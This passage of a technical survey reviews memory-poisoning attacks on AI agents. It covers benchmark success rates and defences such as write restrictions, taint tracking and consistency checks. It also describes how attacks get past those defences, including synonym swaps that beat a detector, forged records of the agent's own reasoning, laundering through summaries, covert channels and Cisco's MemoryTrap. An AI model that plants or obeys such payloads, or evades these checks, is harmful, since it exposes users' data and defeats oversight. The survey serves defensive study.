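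The benchmark compares five memory systems. A-MEM stores a note on each session and links related notes. Graphiti extracts relations between people and things and stores them as a graph. Letta loads a core memory every time and searches a separate archive. Mem0 stores extracted facts, and Memora links extracted facts to the full record of the session they came from.

A language model revised the payloads for each system to strengthen them, using a separate practice environment with different tasks and tools. The table shows the revised payloads' results on GPT-5.6-Luna in 93 runs that each stayed within one area. The last column, calculated from the lengths of the runs, shows how many would contain at least one success if the tasks were independent and equally vulnerable.

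| Memory system | Runs that saved the payload | Later tasks that retrieved it | Acted on, given retrieval | Later tasks affected | Runs affected | Runs affected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98% | 93% | 47% | 44% | 71% | 94% |
| Graphiti | 100% | 31% | 30% | 9% | 30% | 48% |
| Letta | 96% | 72% | 64% | 46% | 51% | 95% |
| Mem0 | 77% | 72% | 29% | 21% | 40% | 75% |
| Memora | 99% | 93% | 32% | 30% | 67% | 86% |

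The retrieval column is a percentage of all later tasks, including those in runs where the system never saved the payload. The share of later tasks affected is therefore the retrieval column multiplied by the column after it. Multiplying by the write rate as well would count failed writes twice. When Mem0 saved the payload, it retrieved it in about 93% of later tasks, compared with the 72% in the table. A write counts as successful even if only a fragment of the payload's meaning is saved.

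Graphiti saved the payload every time but retrieved it in under a third of later tasks. It keeps the text of each session, but its search returns only the relations extracted from that text. In one banking run the researchers examined, the stored session contained the payload word for word, while the retrieved relations did not contain it.

The Letta results are the clearest evidence that sessions are not independent. If each later task had an independent 46% chance of being affected, about 95% of runs would contain at least one success, but only 51% did. In about half of the runs the payload never worked, and in the rest it affected most of the later tasks. Some of this clustering may come from differences between the four areas, which have different goals.

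With these revised payloads, attacks on all five systems succeeded more often in later tasks than in the session where the agent read the payload. For A-MEM, the success rate was 44% in later tasks and 19% in that first session. A security test that ends with the first session would miss most of this harm.

### How a full memory changes the result

The runs in the table began with an empty memory. Yang and colleagues also built longer runs that mix all four areas. They tested these both with and without about 48 sessions of ordinary conversation already in memory.

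| Memory system | Later tasks affected, no earlier history | Later tasks affected, with history | Runs affected, with history |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 8.2% | 4.7% | 31% |
| Graphiti | 2.7% | 1.5% | 13% |
| Letta | 14.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 6.4% | 2.6% | 22% |
| Memora | 8.4% | 5.3% | 45% |

Letta went from the most affected system to the only one with no successes. Yang and colleagues suggest that Letta's existing memories influence which new information enters its core memory and how it summarises that information. The other systems became harder to attack mainly because the payload had more competition in retrieval. In Memora, only about one later task in 19 was affected, but a run had 21 later tasks on average, so 45% of runs contained at least one success.

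Even without the earlier history, the payload rarely worked outside the area it targeted. On A-MEM, it affected 22% of later tasks in the same area but 3.5% of tasks in other areas. The retrieval rate fell only from 82% to 66%, so most of the difference arose because the agent was less likely to act on the text after retrieving it.

Attacks on Mem0 succeeded 80% and 85% of the time in *Trojan Hippo Bench*, while in *MemoryDojo* they affected 21% of later tasks, even when the memory started empty. These figures don't contradict each other, because the benchmarks measure different things. In *Trojan Hippo Bench*, Das and colleagues count one session in which the user raises the topic the payload was designed for. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang and colleagues count every later task, whether or not it offers a natural opportunity for the attack. The benchmarks also use different models and set Mem0 up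 differently.

### Copies of a poisoned memory

Neither benchmark tests whether a user or operator can remove a poisoned memory, but Yang and colleagues traced the source of the retrieved text. In some sessions, it came only from entries written or changed when the agent first read the payload. In others, at least some of it came from later entries, such as the record of a session in which the agent had retrieved the payload and acted on it.

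With the revised payloads, later entries supplied some of the poisoned text in 37% of the sessions that retrieved any on Graphiti and 63% on A-MEM, with the other systems in between. Deleting only the original entry would therefore have left poisoned text in the context of many of these sessions. An operator who deleted the original early could prevent some of the copies. Once copies existed, the operator would have to find every entry derived from the original, including any that a model had reworded.

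### A checklist for reading a reported rate

Experiments start and end at different steps. In the table, "supplied" means the researchers arranged for the step to succeed or chose the request themselves.

| Reported rate | Exposure | Writing | Retrieval | Topic of the later request | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues, write rates up to 99.8% | Supplied | Tested | Not included | Not included | Not included |
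| Pulipaka and colleagues, coupled rates up to 73.9% with a selecting model | Supplied | Tested | Tested | Supplied | Tested |
| Zou and colleagues, main results up to 32.5% | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Supplied | Tested |
| Das and colleagues, 15–100% after 100 sessions | Supplied | Tested | Tested | Supplied | Tested |
| Yang and colleagues, 9–46% of later tasks | Supplied | Tested | Tested | Ordinary tasks in the attacked area | Tested |

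For any other reported rate, these questions help show what it measures:

- What does the percentage count? It may be a share of exposures, saved entries, later sessions or whole runs. The same attack on Memora affected 5.3% of tasks and 45% of runs.
- How did the payload get into memory? If the researchers put it there themselves, the result says nothing about whether a web page could.
- Who chose the later request? A request on the attacked topic gives the rate for sessions of that kind, and the reader still has to estimate how often they occur.
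- How much was already in the store? An empty or small store makes retrieval easier, and some systems respond very differently once they hold a long history.
- Which system did the researchers use to develop the payload? A rate measured on that same system may not apply to another model or memory design.
- How many attempts does one success represent? Counting the best of several attack texts gives a higher rate than any single text would achieve.
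- What did the agent have to do? Mentioning a brand, attempting a payment and sending every personal detail to the attacker are very different standards of success.

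## Which defences enforce the assumed limits

A limit in a threat model, such as the attacker's inability to write to the memory store, holds only if something in the system enforces it. Some defences enforce it with a rule in the surrounding program that applies whatever the model decides. Others change the model's instructions or screen memory entries for suspicious features, which makes attacks fail more often in tests.

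If an attack fails in all of n independent trials, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the 95% confidence level. Sixty failures in sixty trials are therefore compatible with a success rate of about 5%, and they are evidence only about the attack that the researchers tried. But a rule in the program can exclude a whole class of attacks, as long as the rule's conditions hold.

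### Telling the model what not to save

A developer can start by adding an instruction to the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested several versions on agents that save memories through a tool. In the plain version, the developer tells the model not to save a memory just because outside content asks for it. The optimised version came from an automatic search that repeatedly revised the instruction against evasive attacks. Developers can also mark outside content with tags and remind the model not to save anything inside them. The researchers also combined this marking with the plain instruction.

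The researchers then reran their attack search with access to the defended prompt format. This makes it an adaptive attack, meaning one revised with knowledge of the defence. The table gives write rates for behaviour goals.

| Model | No defence | Optimised instruction | Optimised, adaptive attack | Instruction and marking | Instruction and marking, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.0% | 2.6% | 16.0% | 26.4% |
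| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 1.2% | 15.2% | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 6.2% | 64.6% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 0.4% | 25.2% | 68.2% | 56.4% |

The optimised instruction cut Kimi's write rate to 6.2% under the original attack, but the adaptive attack raised it to 64.6%. A developer who tested only the original attack would have thought the problem nearly solved. DeepSeek's write rate under the adaptive attack was either 25.2% (the paper's table) or 21.8% (its text), both far above the 0.4% under the original attack.

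With the prompt defences, Claude and Gemini had write rates at or near zero under both attacks. Even the plain instruction reduced Gemini's write rate from 88.6% to zero, but it left GPT-5.4's at 96.8%. No version of the prompt worked well on all six models. When the prompt combined the instruction with marking, Kimi resisted both attacks, but DeepSeek still saved more than half of the planted memories.

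Attacks could succeed more often than the adaptive rates show, because the adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the original. With the plain instruction, for example, Claude saved 21.0% of the memories under the original attack and 6.6% under the adaptive one. An attacker could use whichever works better, and a more thorough search might find a stronger attack than either. The zeros for Claude may not hold against stronger attacks either. In the single-email study by Zhang and colleagues, every handwritten payload failed against an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.6, but payloads written by a trained model often succeeded.

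With both the plain and optimised versions of these instructions, the models still saved what users directly asked them to save. The task is harder when a user asks the model to remember the deadline in an attached contract, because the model must save something from outside content and ignore the rest.

Pulipaka and colleagues also tested scanners, separate models that find and remove the payload before the assistant reads the document. The best scored above 0.96 for locating payloads. However, an attacker who can practise on a copy of the assistant may also be able to practise on a copy of its scanner.

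### Restricting what the program saves

The program can also limit what reaches the store, so that the outcome no longer depends on the model recognising an attack. Das and colleagues tested two such restrictions on their email assistant. One allows only the user's messages into the store, excluding tool output and the assistant's replies, which may repeat text from a hostile email.

This doesn't work for an explicit list, where the model saves entries by calling a tool, because a payload could still cause the model to make the call. The researchers therefore left that combination out.

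The other restriction stops all saving once a session has read untrusted content. When a tool such as inbox search returns results, the program sets a flag and ignores every later attempt to write to memory in that session. This also works for an explicit list, because the model's calls to the memory tool then have no effect.

Both restrictions depend on the program being able to distinguish the user's words from a stranger's. It can't do this for the pre-filled links that Microsoft described, or for text that a user pastes into the chat from a web page.

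The second restriction would also limit a browsing agent more than an email assistant. Many conversations with an email assistant never involve the inbox, so the program can save from them normally. An agent that reads web pages in nearly every session would save almost nothing. If it stored only the user's messages, it could still remember what the user had asked for, but not what it had found.

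### What four defences cost

Das and colleagues also tested an 80-character limit on each stored entry and a form of taint tracking, which labels data from untrusted sources and restricts what the agent may do after retrieving it. They ran a separate attack search against each defence, so the results account for an attacker who adapts to the defence. The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro with a vector store, after 100 harmless sessions.

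| Defence | Step it targets | Attack success | Mean utility | Harmonic mean of utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 85% | 99% | 99% |
| Store only user messages | Writing | 5% | 89% | 70% |
| Save nothing after untrusted content | Writing | 5% | 71% | 0% |
| Entries of at most 80 characters | Retrieval | 30% | 89% | 88% |
| Taint tracking | Action | 0% | 71% | 0% |

With either write restriction, attacks still succeeded in 5% of runs, or about three in 60. Gemini had the same rate with no memory and no defences, so the remaining thefts may not have depended on memory.

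Utility is the success rate on seven kinds of ordinary task:

- recalling facts that the user stated
- recalling them after about a million tokens of other text
- recalling the assistant's own suggestions
- recalling something from a session in which the assistant read the inbox
- sending a reply that the user has dictated in full
- sending a reply based on facts saved in a session that read the inbox
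- sending a reply that combines the inbox's contents with facts from earlier sessions

The ordinary mean can hide the complete failure of one of these tasks, so the researchers also report the harmonic mean. For success rates u₁ to u₇, it is

H = 7 / (1/u₁ + … + 1/u₇)

When the program stored only user messages, its success rate at recalling the assistant's suggestions fell from 95% to 25%. If the other six rates were 100%, the ordinary mean would be 625/7, or 89%. The harmonic mean would be 7/(6 + 4), or 70%, because the rate of 0.25 contributes 1/0.25 = 4 to the denominator. Both results match the table.

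The harmonic mean, H, approaches zero as any one success rate does, because the reciprocal of that rate grows without limit, however well the other tasks go. If the agent saves nothing after reading untrusted content, two of the seven kinds of task become impossible, because both need memories from a session in which the agent read the inbox. With the other five at 100%, the ordinary mean is 500/7, or 71%, while H is zero.

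A harmonic mean of zero means that something has stopped working, but users may not need it. An assistant that never sends email, for example, would lose little from a rule against sending. Das and colleagues compared three patterns of use and found that the best defence depended on the pattern. Saving nothing after untrusted content appears worked best when users mostly wanted the assistant to recall things, while storing only user messages worked best when they mostly wanted help with email.

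Restricting what an agent stores can even improve its performance. With Mem0 and Gemini, storing only user messages raised the success rate by 42 percentage points on two kinds of email reply. The researchers attribute the gain to more precise stored facts, because the assistant's own messages had added clutter.

The limit on entry length, unlike the write restrictions, is meant to split a payload, so that the retriever returns, say, the part about tax without the part about sending data to the attacker. An 80-character entry is less than a fifth as long as the average successful attack email in a small sample. But an attacker can write a shorter payload, and the search found some that fit.

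Short entries on the explicit list did not protect Gemini. Attack success stayed at 85%, while mean utility fell from 74% to 59%. One reason may be that the program loads the whole list in every session, so the pieces of a split payload would reach the model together.

### Checking memories against one another

A poisoned entry can look harmless when a filter checks it alone. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares the retrieved entries with one another. The agent's model works out how it would handle the request using each entry separately. The system reduces each answer to a chain of entities and relations, measures how far that chain differs from the others, and removes entries whose chains differ by more than a threshold. It keeps the rejected chains as lessons and compares the agent's later plans with them.

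This check was tested on a health-records agent against AgentPoison, the direct-write attack with trigger phrases. Without a defence, the attack's retrieval and end-to-end success rates were both 100%. With the check, retrieval success fell to about 2% or less in all four configurations, but end-to-end success was still between 6% and 36%. The paper's headline reduction of over 95% fits the retrieval figures much better than the end-to-end ones. Against a MINJA-style attack, which works through ordinary requests, the check reduced average success from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% on a small Llama model.

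With the defence, the health-records agent's ordinary accuracy fell from 83.0% to 71.3% in one configuration and rose by 1.3 points in another. The agent also has to reason separately about every retrieved entry, which adds model calls to each request.

The check worked better when the retriever returned more entries. In one configuration, end-to-end attack success fell from 42% with two entries to 4% with eight, because a larger group gives a clearer majority. The sleeper study's retrieval tests support the opposite choice, since returning fewer entries kept more poisoned ones out. A developer who returns fewer entries for that reason would weaken this kind of check.

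Wei and colleagues assume that most memories are genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that makes this assumption false. The attacker can write directly to the memory store and inserts forged records of the agent's own reasoning, in which the agent appears to have already carried out certain safety checks. The attacker then adds more forged records that cite the first ones as precedent, until most of the records are forged.

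With A-MemGuard in place, this attack still succeeded against a health-records agent in all 50 trials on each of three models. A-MemGuard reduced the success rate only from 52% to 46% on a question-answering agent and from 48% to 38% on a shopping agent. The clean runs used for comparison began with an empty store, so the attacked store may have held few or no genuine records for the forged ones to outnumber. That would make the test an extreme case, although a new user's agent would also have few genuine records.

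Karamchandani and colleagues also built a filter that scores new entries for signs of forgery, such as stock phrases and claims of a perfect record. It cut the attack success rate to between 0% and 6% and rejected none of 326 genuine records. But it gave no significant protection in a preliminary test against an attacker who knew its patterns and paraphrased to avoid them.

An attacker who controls web content would find it much harder to flood a store with forged records, because the agent would have to read and save each one. But this attacker may not need a majority. If the store's only note about printer ink is false, no genuine entry contradicts it. A consistency check works better for repeated procedures, where the store holds many correct examples, than for one-off facts about a user.

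*MemShield* (Deshmukh and Das) looks for coordinated attacks in the metadata of memory entries instead of their content. It assumes attackers who control several accounts, a data feed or an internal program that writes to memory. A single entry saved from one web page would probably leave no sign of coordination in the metadata.

### Detecting entries that match too well

Gowda's detector, MEMSAD, screens entries before the program saves them. It exploits the fact that a poisoned entry has to resemble the requests it targets. The detector keeps a history H of recent requests and gives each candidate entry c the score

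s(c) = max cos(E(c), E(q)), over all requests q in H

where E is the embedding model. It rejects the entry if

s(c) > μ + κσ

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of known genuine entries, and κ sets how strict the detector is. Gowda used κ = 2.

If the history contains the targeted request and the entry resembles that request more than any other, the detector and the retriever measure the same similarity. Any small, continuous change to the entry's embedding that lowers the detector's score then also lowers the retrieval score. Gowda proves that only detectors whose score rises with the retrieval score have this property. The version used in the tests averages s(c) with the entry's mean similarity to all recent requests, which catches attacks spread over many requests, but its link between detection and retrieval depends on a further assumption.

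Gowda also states a condition under which detection is certain. Let Δ be the poisoned entry's similarity to the targeted request minus that of the best genuine entry. The guarantee applies if

Δ > κσ + η

where η is the error in estimating the threshold from a limited sample. The targeted request must also be in the history and must not be unusual compared with the other requests, and the attacker must not have influenced that history.

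This condition leaves out many entries that the retriever would select. In the earlier running shoes example, the retriever returned the false note although the note scored 0.05 less than the best genuine one, so Δ = −0.05 and the guarantee does not apply. The guarantee also does not cover a user's first request on a subject.

In Gowda's tests, the detector caught 40% of the MINJA-type entries and 20% of the InjecMEM-type ones, with no false alarms on legitimate entries. It caught all of the AgentPoison entries when Gowda calibrated it on requests that contained the trigger, and none otherwise. The legitimate entries were synthetic, and a real user's store might produce false alarms because an accurate note about something the user often asks about also resembles the user's requests.

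An attacker who knew the detector's settings then replaced about four or five words per entry with synonyms. Between 80% and 100% of the entries evaded detection, and their retrieval rate did not fall. If each replacement moves the embedding by at most ε, r replacements change the detection score and the retrieval score by at most r · ε each. In these tests the bound was about 5.1 × 0.004, or 0.02. A change that small can bring an entry just under the detector's threshold without moving it below the next entry in the ranking.

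Gowda's combination of three other defences caught every attack with no false alarms. A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that the system adds to the entries it writes, carries half the weight in that combination. This makes sense against an attacker who inserts entries from outside, but when an agent reads a hostile page, the system itself saves the payload and would presumably mark it as genuine. Gowda acknowledges that watermarking fails when an agent saves content automatically.

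### Taint tracking step by step

None of the screening methods above can be certain of catching a poisoned entry that looks like a genuine one. Taint tracking doesn't have to, because it restricts what the agent can do after retrieving anything that might have come from a stranger. In the version that Das and colleagues tested, every session and every memory is either clean or tainted. The developer lists the tools that read outside content, such as inbox search, and the tools that send data out, such as those for sending email. The program then enforces four rules:

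1. A session starts clean. It becomes tainted when the agent uses a tool that reads outside content or retrieves a tainted memory.
2. A tainted session stays tainted until it ends.
3. Every memory permanently takes the label that its session had at the time of writing.
4. In a tainted session, the program blocks every tool that sends data out.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the attack succeeds, and a planted memory causes the agent to email the user's tax details to the attacker in a later session.

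- By rule 4, the later session must have been clean when the agent sent the email.
- The planted memory can have caused the email only if it was in the context, so the agent had already retrieved it.
- The agent saved that memory after reading the attacker's email. By rules 1 and 2, the earlier session was tainted by then, and by rule 3 the memory is tainted too.
- By rule 1, retrieving a tainted memory tainted the later session, and by rule 2 it stayed tainted.

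The later session would have to be both clean and tainted when the agent sent the email, which is impossible.

The argument holds regardless of how the payload is worded, which model reads it or how the retriever ranks entries, so knowing these details doesn't help an attacker. The rules also cover copies of a poisoned memory, which were common in *MemoryDojo*, by Yang and colleagues. Any session that retrieves the original is tainted, so anything it saves is tainted too.

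The proof rules out the use of a sending tool, but a false preference can still change the assistant's answers. It covers purchases only if the developer has put the purchasing tool on the blocked list.

The defence may also reduce utility more than the benchmark suggests. As described, the task of writing a reply that combines the inbox's contents with earlier facts requires the agent to read untrusted content and then send an email, which rule 4 forbids. Yet the researchers name two other kinds of task as failures, and a mean utility of 71% across the seven kinds leaves no room for a third complete failure.

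In addition, taint spreads as the agent is used. Suppose that 10% of the entries in a store are tainted and the retriever returns eight. If it picked them at random, the chance of at least one tainted entry would be

1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 57%

More than half of all sessions would then lose the ability to send, and everything they saved afterwards would be tainted too.

A web address can carry data to the site's owner, so a browsing agent's tool for opening addresses both reads outside content and sends data out. Under a strict reading of the rules, the agent could open only one page per session. A developer would have to relax the rules, for instance by allowing only addresses that the user supplied, and then show that the relaxed version still prevents data from leaking.

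### Conditions for the guarantee

The proof takes the labels as given. Das and colleagues state that it assumes complete taint tracking and does not cover laundering or covert channels.

Complete labelling means that the developer has listed every tool that can return a stranger's text. For example, a calendar tool belongs on the list because strangers can send invitations, even though it might seem to contain only the user's own data. If the developer forgets such a tool, the session stays marked as clean after the agent reads the attacker's text.

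Laundering turns tainted content into a clean entry. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term for summaries that keep an instruction's effect but lose the fact that it came from an untrusted page. It proposes that a summary may preserve information but must never give it more authority than its source had. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes three ways for laundering to happen:

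- The agent rewrites a page in its own words, so that the saved note looks like its own.
- A trusted tool returns content that the attacker controls.
- The attacker plants several items that seem to confirm one another.

The four rules handle the first of these, because a summary takes its session's label even if it sounds harmless. The second can defeat them, because an agent might copy text from a web page into the user's notes and read it weeks later through a notes tool that the developer listed as trusted. The third threatens systems that trust a claim more when several sources agree.

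A covert channel carries data out through an action that isn't treated as sending. For instance, an agent could put the user's details into a search query if the developer had not thought of the search tool as a way to send data.

Louck's own design fixes a memory's recorded origin when the program saves it, based on the channel the memory arrived through. A tool's output counts as untrusted if any of its inputs were. If the crucial detail of an action, such as the payee, comes from an untrusted memory, the program requires confirmation from two independent trusted sources or the user's approval of that exact action. This would avoid much of the disruption caused by blocking all sending, since a user could approve a legitimate payment or reply.

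Louck reports that, in tests on eight models, laundering attacks succeeded up to 68% of the time against other types of defence and 0% of the time against this design. A program also checked all 3,270 reachable states of a small formal model of the design, with three memories and at most two sessions. It found none in which an untrusted memory caused a consequential action without the required confirmation. A further argument extends the result to larger systems, but Louck did part of it by hand.

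This guarantee also depends on correct labels, because Louck assumes the program always identifies the channel correctly. The program must also work out which memories influenced a particular detail, which rules for whole sessions don't require. An account number copied from a web page is easy to trace, but if a memory persuaded the agent to skip a check, there may be no such detail to trace.

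## Attacks that analysts leave out of scope

Most analyses of attacks through web content assume that the attacker can't write directly to the agent's memory store. An attacker with that access could insert a false entry and label it as trusted, so labels that record where a memory came from would no longer help. The assumption keeps experiments manageable, but developers who rely on the results need to check that it holds for their own agents.

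### The list in the eTAMP study

Zou and colleagues, who devised the product-page attack, name six cases outside the scope of their study:

- direct prompt injection, in which the attacker supplies text through the system prompt or the model's programming interface
- direct access to the memory database, for reading or writing
- consolidated memory
- attacks on the operating system, the network or the browser, such as intercepting the traffic between the agent and a website
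- memory shared between users or agents, which could also leak one user's information to another
- users who deliberately tell the agent to do harm

Unlike the other exclusions, consolidated memory is a property of the victim's agent. A seller faces whatever memory design the shopper uses, so excluding this one limits what the study can conclude but does not stop sellers from targeting agents that use it.

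### Five threat models compared

The table compares this list with four other threat models, including the one in *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026). *MemSecBench* follows 310 planted memories through writing, use and later removal, and tests each on 24 combinations of agent program, memory system and model.

Each cell gives the stated reason for leaving the attack out. "Implied" means the limits on the attacker rule the attack out without naming it.

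| Attack | Zou and colleagues | Das and colleagues | Dash and colleagues | Yang and colleagues, *MemoryDojo* | Chen and colleagues, *MemSecBench* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct writes to the store | Unrealistic | Less realistic | Stronger threat | Implied | No reason given |
| Malicious users | No reason given | Less realistic | Stronger threat | Implied | Partly tested |
| Memory shared between users | Unrealistic | Not mentioned | Stronger threat | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
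| Changed system prompt or agent code | Outside the study's focus | No reason given | Stronger threat | No reason given | Implied |
| Altered model weights | No reason given | Implied | Implied | Not mentioned | Implied |
| Compromised embedding model or retriever | Not mentioned | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Stolen accounts or infrastructure | No reason given | No reason given | Stronger threat | Not mentioned | Access assumed, not modelled |
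| Theft of memory contents by querying | Unrealistic, for shared memory | Implied | Implied | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Denial of service | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Consolidated memory | Too costly to test | Tested | Tested | Tested | Tested |

### Unrealistic, too strong or too expensive

Whether an attacker is realistic depends on the deployed system, so the answer can differ between agents. For example, a marketplace seller has no password to a shopper's memory database. That is a good reason to exclude direct writes, unless the shopper's software gives the seller an equivalent ability.

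Other exclusions make sense if the attacker is so strong that memory no longer matters. Someone who can rewrite the system prompt, for example, already controls the agent in every session. Dash and colleagues exclude privileged attackers on narrower grounds, calling them stronger and "orthogonal" to the weaknesses they study, since an attacker who can write to the store doesn't need to get text past the memory writer. That justifies a separate study, but memory can still matter to a strong attacker whose access is brief, because a planted memory can outlast that access.

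Of the reasons for leaving an attack out of scope, cost is the least reassuring, because it has no bearing on how likely or harmful the attack is. Zou and colleagues excluded consolidated memory for this reason, and other researchers have since tested it. In *MemSecBench*, complete attacks succeeded in 34% to 62% of cases with Mem0 and in 39% to 56% with A-MEM, depending on the agent program and the model. In some of these cases the payload arrived in the user's own conversation, so the figures aren't success rates for attacks through web pages, but they do show that consolidation alone doesn't prevent these attacks.

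### Direct writes and forged reasoning

Karamchandani and colleagues, in their July 2026 study of forged reasoning, start from the power that most of these analyses exclude. Their attacker can write to the memory store, and they argue that real deployments offer several ways to get this access:

- a compromised plugin or tool that has permission to write to memory
- a store that several users or agents share
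- an insider who can reach the database

In one example of the plugin route, the security company Salt Labs reported flaws in ChatGPT plugins that allowed unauthorised writes to a user's context.

In the health-records test, the forged entries list the patient data as already checked by an earlier stage, so the agent imports it unchecked. Such a record is persuasive because skipping finished work is normally sensible. None of the forged entries contains an instruction or a false fact about the outside world.

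Without a defence, the attack always worked on the health-records agent but only about half the time on the question-answering and shopping agents. The researchers attribute the difference to competing evidence. The question-answering agent had two retrieved passages and the shopping agent had three product listings, while nothing in the health-records agent's context contradicted the forged history. These rates may not apply to current products, because the models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, are old and the environments were simulated.

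Write access gave this attacker three advantages that control of a web page would not. The attacker chose the exact wording, so the entries matched the format of the agent's own records. They could add entries as often as they liked. They also set the labels, marking each forged record as written by the agent and verified. As a result, the declared-source check in the researchers' own defence accepted the records, and only an analysis of the text caught them. Taint tracking would fail in the same way if an attacker could set the labels.

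An attacker can also invent a history for the agent without write access. Dash and colleagues did this by planting false records of past success through outside content. An attacker who controls only web content can attempt the same deception, but with less control over the wording and none over the label.

### When outside content gains write access

A threat model lists what the attacker can do at the start. Analysts can safely exclude an ability only if the attacker can't gain it by using the listed ones. An agent that can install software may break this condition, because software can do things that text cannot.

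The network equipment company Cisco demonstrated this on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in an attack called MemoryTrap. The attacker's starting position is close to that of a web-content attacker, since all they do is publish a code repository. From there the attack goes through these steps:

- A user asks the agent to set up the repository.
- The agent sees that some software packages are missing and offers to install them.
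- The user approves.
- The installation runs a script that came with the repository, with the user's own permissions.
- The script overwrites the agent's memory files for every project on the machine.

The attacker now has write access without stealing a password. The memory writer never evaluates the payload, so write rates measured on web pages don't apply. The outcome depends mainly on whether the user approves the installation.

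The script also changed the agent's settings so that the attacker's text entered the context before every prompt, and it switched automatic memory back on whenever the user started the program. Cisco first planted a harmless instruction about how to begin each answer, and the agent followed it on every prompt. Cisco then planted a second payload, and the agent advised the user to keep a secret access key in a source file that goes into the shared code, and gave no warning. Cisco reported no success rates for these demonstrations. It also did not test an attack that starts one step earlier, with a web page that recommends a malicious package.

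In the post *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, uses the case to illustrate its category of memory and context poisoning. The author, who took part in the Cisco research, stresses that the workflow was ordinary. Programming agents are expected to offer to install missing packages, so a monitor that looks for odd agent behaviour might find nothing at that point.

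Since version 2.1.50, Claude Code no longer puts user memories in the system prompt. This gives a poisoned memory file less authority, but a script can still alter the file. According to Cisco, Anthropic considers the user of the machine fully trusted, lets scripts running as the user change settings and memories by design, and holds users responsible for checking what they install.

Leaving direct writes to memory files out of scope is reasonable for programs that people run themselves, since any script with the user's permissions could do plenty of damage without involving an agent. It is less reasonable when the agent proposes the installation and the user only agrees to it. A developer who wants to keep direct writes out of scope could run installed software under an account that can't change the memory files, so that the system enforces the exclusion.

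### Whether MemoryTrap spreads between users

*Agentic AI memory attacks spread across sessions and users* is an April 2026 Help Net Security interview with Idan Habler of Cisco. Its introduction describes MemoryTrap as a demonstration of how one poisoned memory can spread across sessions, users and subagents (helper agents that handle part of a main agent's task). Habler is more cautious in his answers, saying that a poisoned memory might spread this way when systems share context.

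Cisco's technical account supports only part of the claim. It documents persistence across projects, sessions and restarts on a single machine. It mentions bad practices reaching team members who use the same tools, but only as a possible consequence. The account, the interview and the OWASP post all come from people who worked on the same research, so they don't corroborate one another. An attack could plausibly spread between users wherever they share memory, but nobody has demonstrated this with MemoryTrap.

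A poisoned programming agent could also affect colleagues' agents without any shared memory. If it writes insecure code into a common repository, another person's agent may later read that code and copy the pattern. The second agent would be compromised by content it read, as in an ordinary attack, but that content would come from a trusted colleague.

### Malicious users and shared memory

Analysts usually exclude malicious users because people have little reason to attack their own assistant. That is convincing for private memory, but MINJA exploits shared memory, where one user's conversation can change what the agent does for another. Karamchandani and colleagues consider shared stores realistic in systems with several users or agents and expect their attack to be worse there, but they tested only one agent with one store.

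Shared memory also matters when every user is honest, because it changes what a web page can achieve. Suppose that 100 colleagues each have an agent, and that in a given month each agent has a 1% chance of reading an attacker's page and saving its content. With private stores, the attacker can expect to poison one colleague's memory. If all 100 agents use the same store, the chance that it contains the poisoned entry is

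1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

assuming the agents browse independently. From then on, all 100 colleagues' sessions could retrieve the entry. The expected number of people exposed to it rises from 1 to about 63.

Retrieval partly offsets this, because a store that 100 people write to has more genuine entries competing with the poisoned one. The larger store would offer little protection on an obscure subject, such as a supplier that only two of them deal with. None of the five studies in the table measures this trade-off, so their results should not be applied to a team's shared assistant.

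Habler recommends scanning data passed between agents, recording the origin of every memory, and being able to quarantine corrupted entries quickly. These are sensible precautions, although scanning shares the weakness of any filter that looks for suspicious text. Help Net Security gives no measurements of how well they work.

*MemSecBench* lets the attacker speak to the agent as a user. In one case, the attacker uses a conversation with a smart-home assistant to plant a standing rule to share device faults, lock details, camera details and a network overview with an after-sales group without asking again. When the homeowner later requested a maintenance summary, the agent sent the group all four kinds of information in each of the four configurations that Chen and colleagues examined closely. In a real home, the attacker would need access to the assistant, which the benchmark assumes.

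In the headline results, an average of 84.2% of the planted memories persisted in the store and 50.3% of attacks succeeded from end to end. These averages combine memories that arrived through documents with others that arrived through the user's conversation, so they are a poor estimate for web pages alone, though a fair measure of what happens once hostile content is inside the agent's workflow.

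### Changed system prompts and agent code

The argument from strength supports this exclusion best, since an attacker who controls the agent's standing instructions gains little from a note in its memory. But a threat model may separate the system prompt from memory more clearly than the agent does. The version of Claude Code that Cisco evaluated loaded the first 200 lines of the memory files into the system prompt, so anyone who could change those lines could change part of the system prompt.

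The same is true of any design that puts saved memories in the system prompt, including the explicit list that Das and colleagues tested. They assume the attacker can't modify the system prompt, but a successful attack on that design adds a line to it. The restriction makes sense only if it refers to the part the developer wrote. A threat model should specify this, because models may treat everything in the system prompt as equally authoritative.

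The agent's code and settings raise a similar problem. MemoryTrap changed configuration files as well as memories. Even if a user deleted the poisoned memories, the altered settings would have kept inserting the attacker's text.

### Altered weights and poisoned training data

Zou and colleagues study only attacks during use, but they note that developers train models on web content, so hostile text could also affect a model's weights and cause more lasting changes in behaviour. They criticise an earlier attack of this type because it works only if victims download and use a model the attacker has trained.

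Anyone who publishes a web page might have it collected for training, so an attacker who controls web content already has some access to training data. But they can't control whether a developer collects the page, whether it passes filtering, or how much it influences the model among a vast number of other pages. Any effect would also appear only in a later model.

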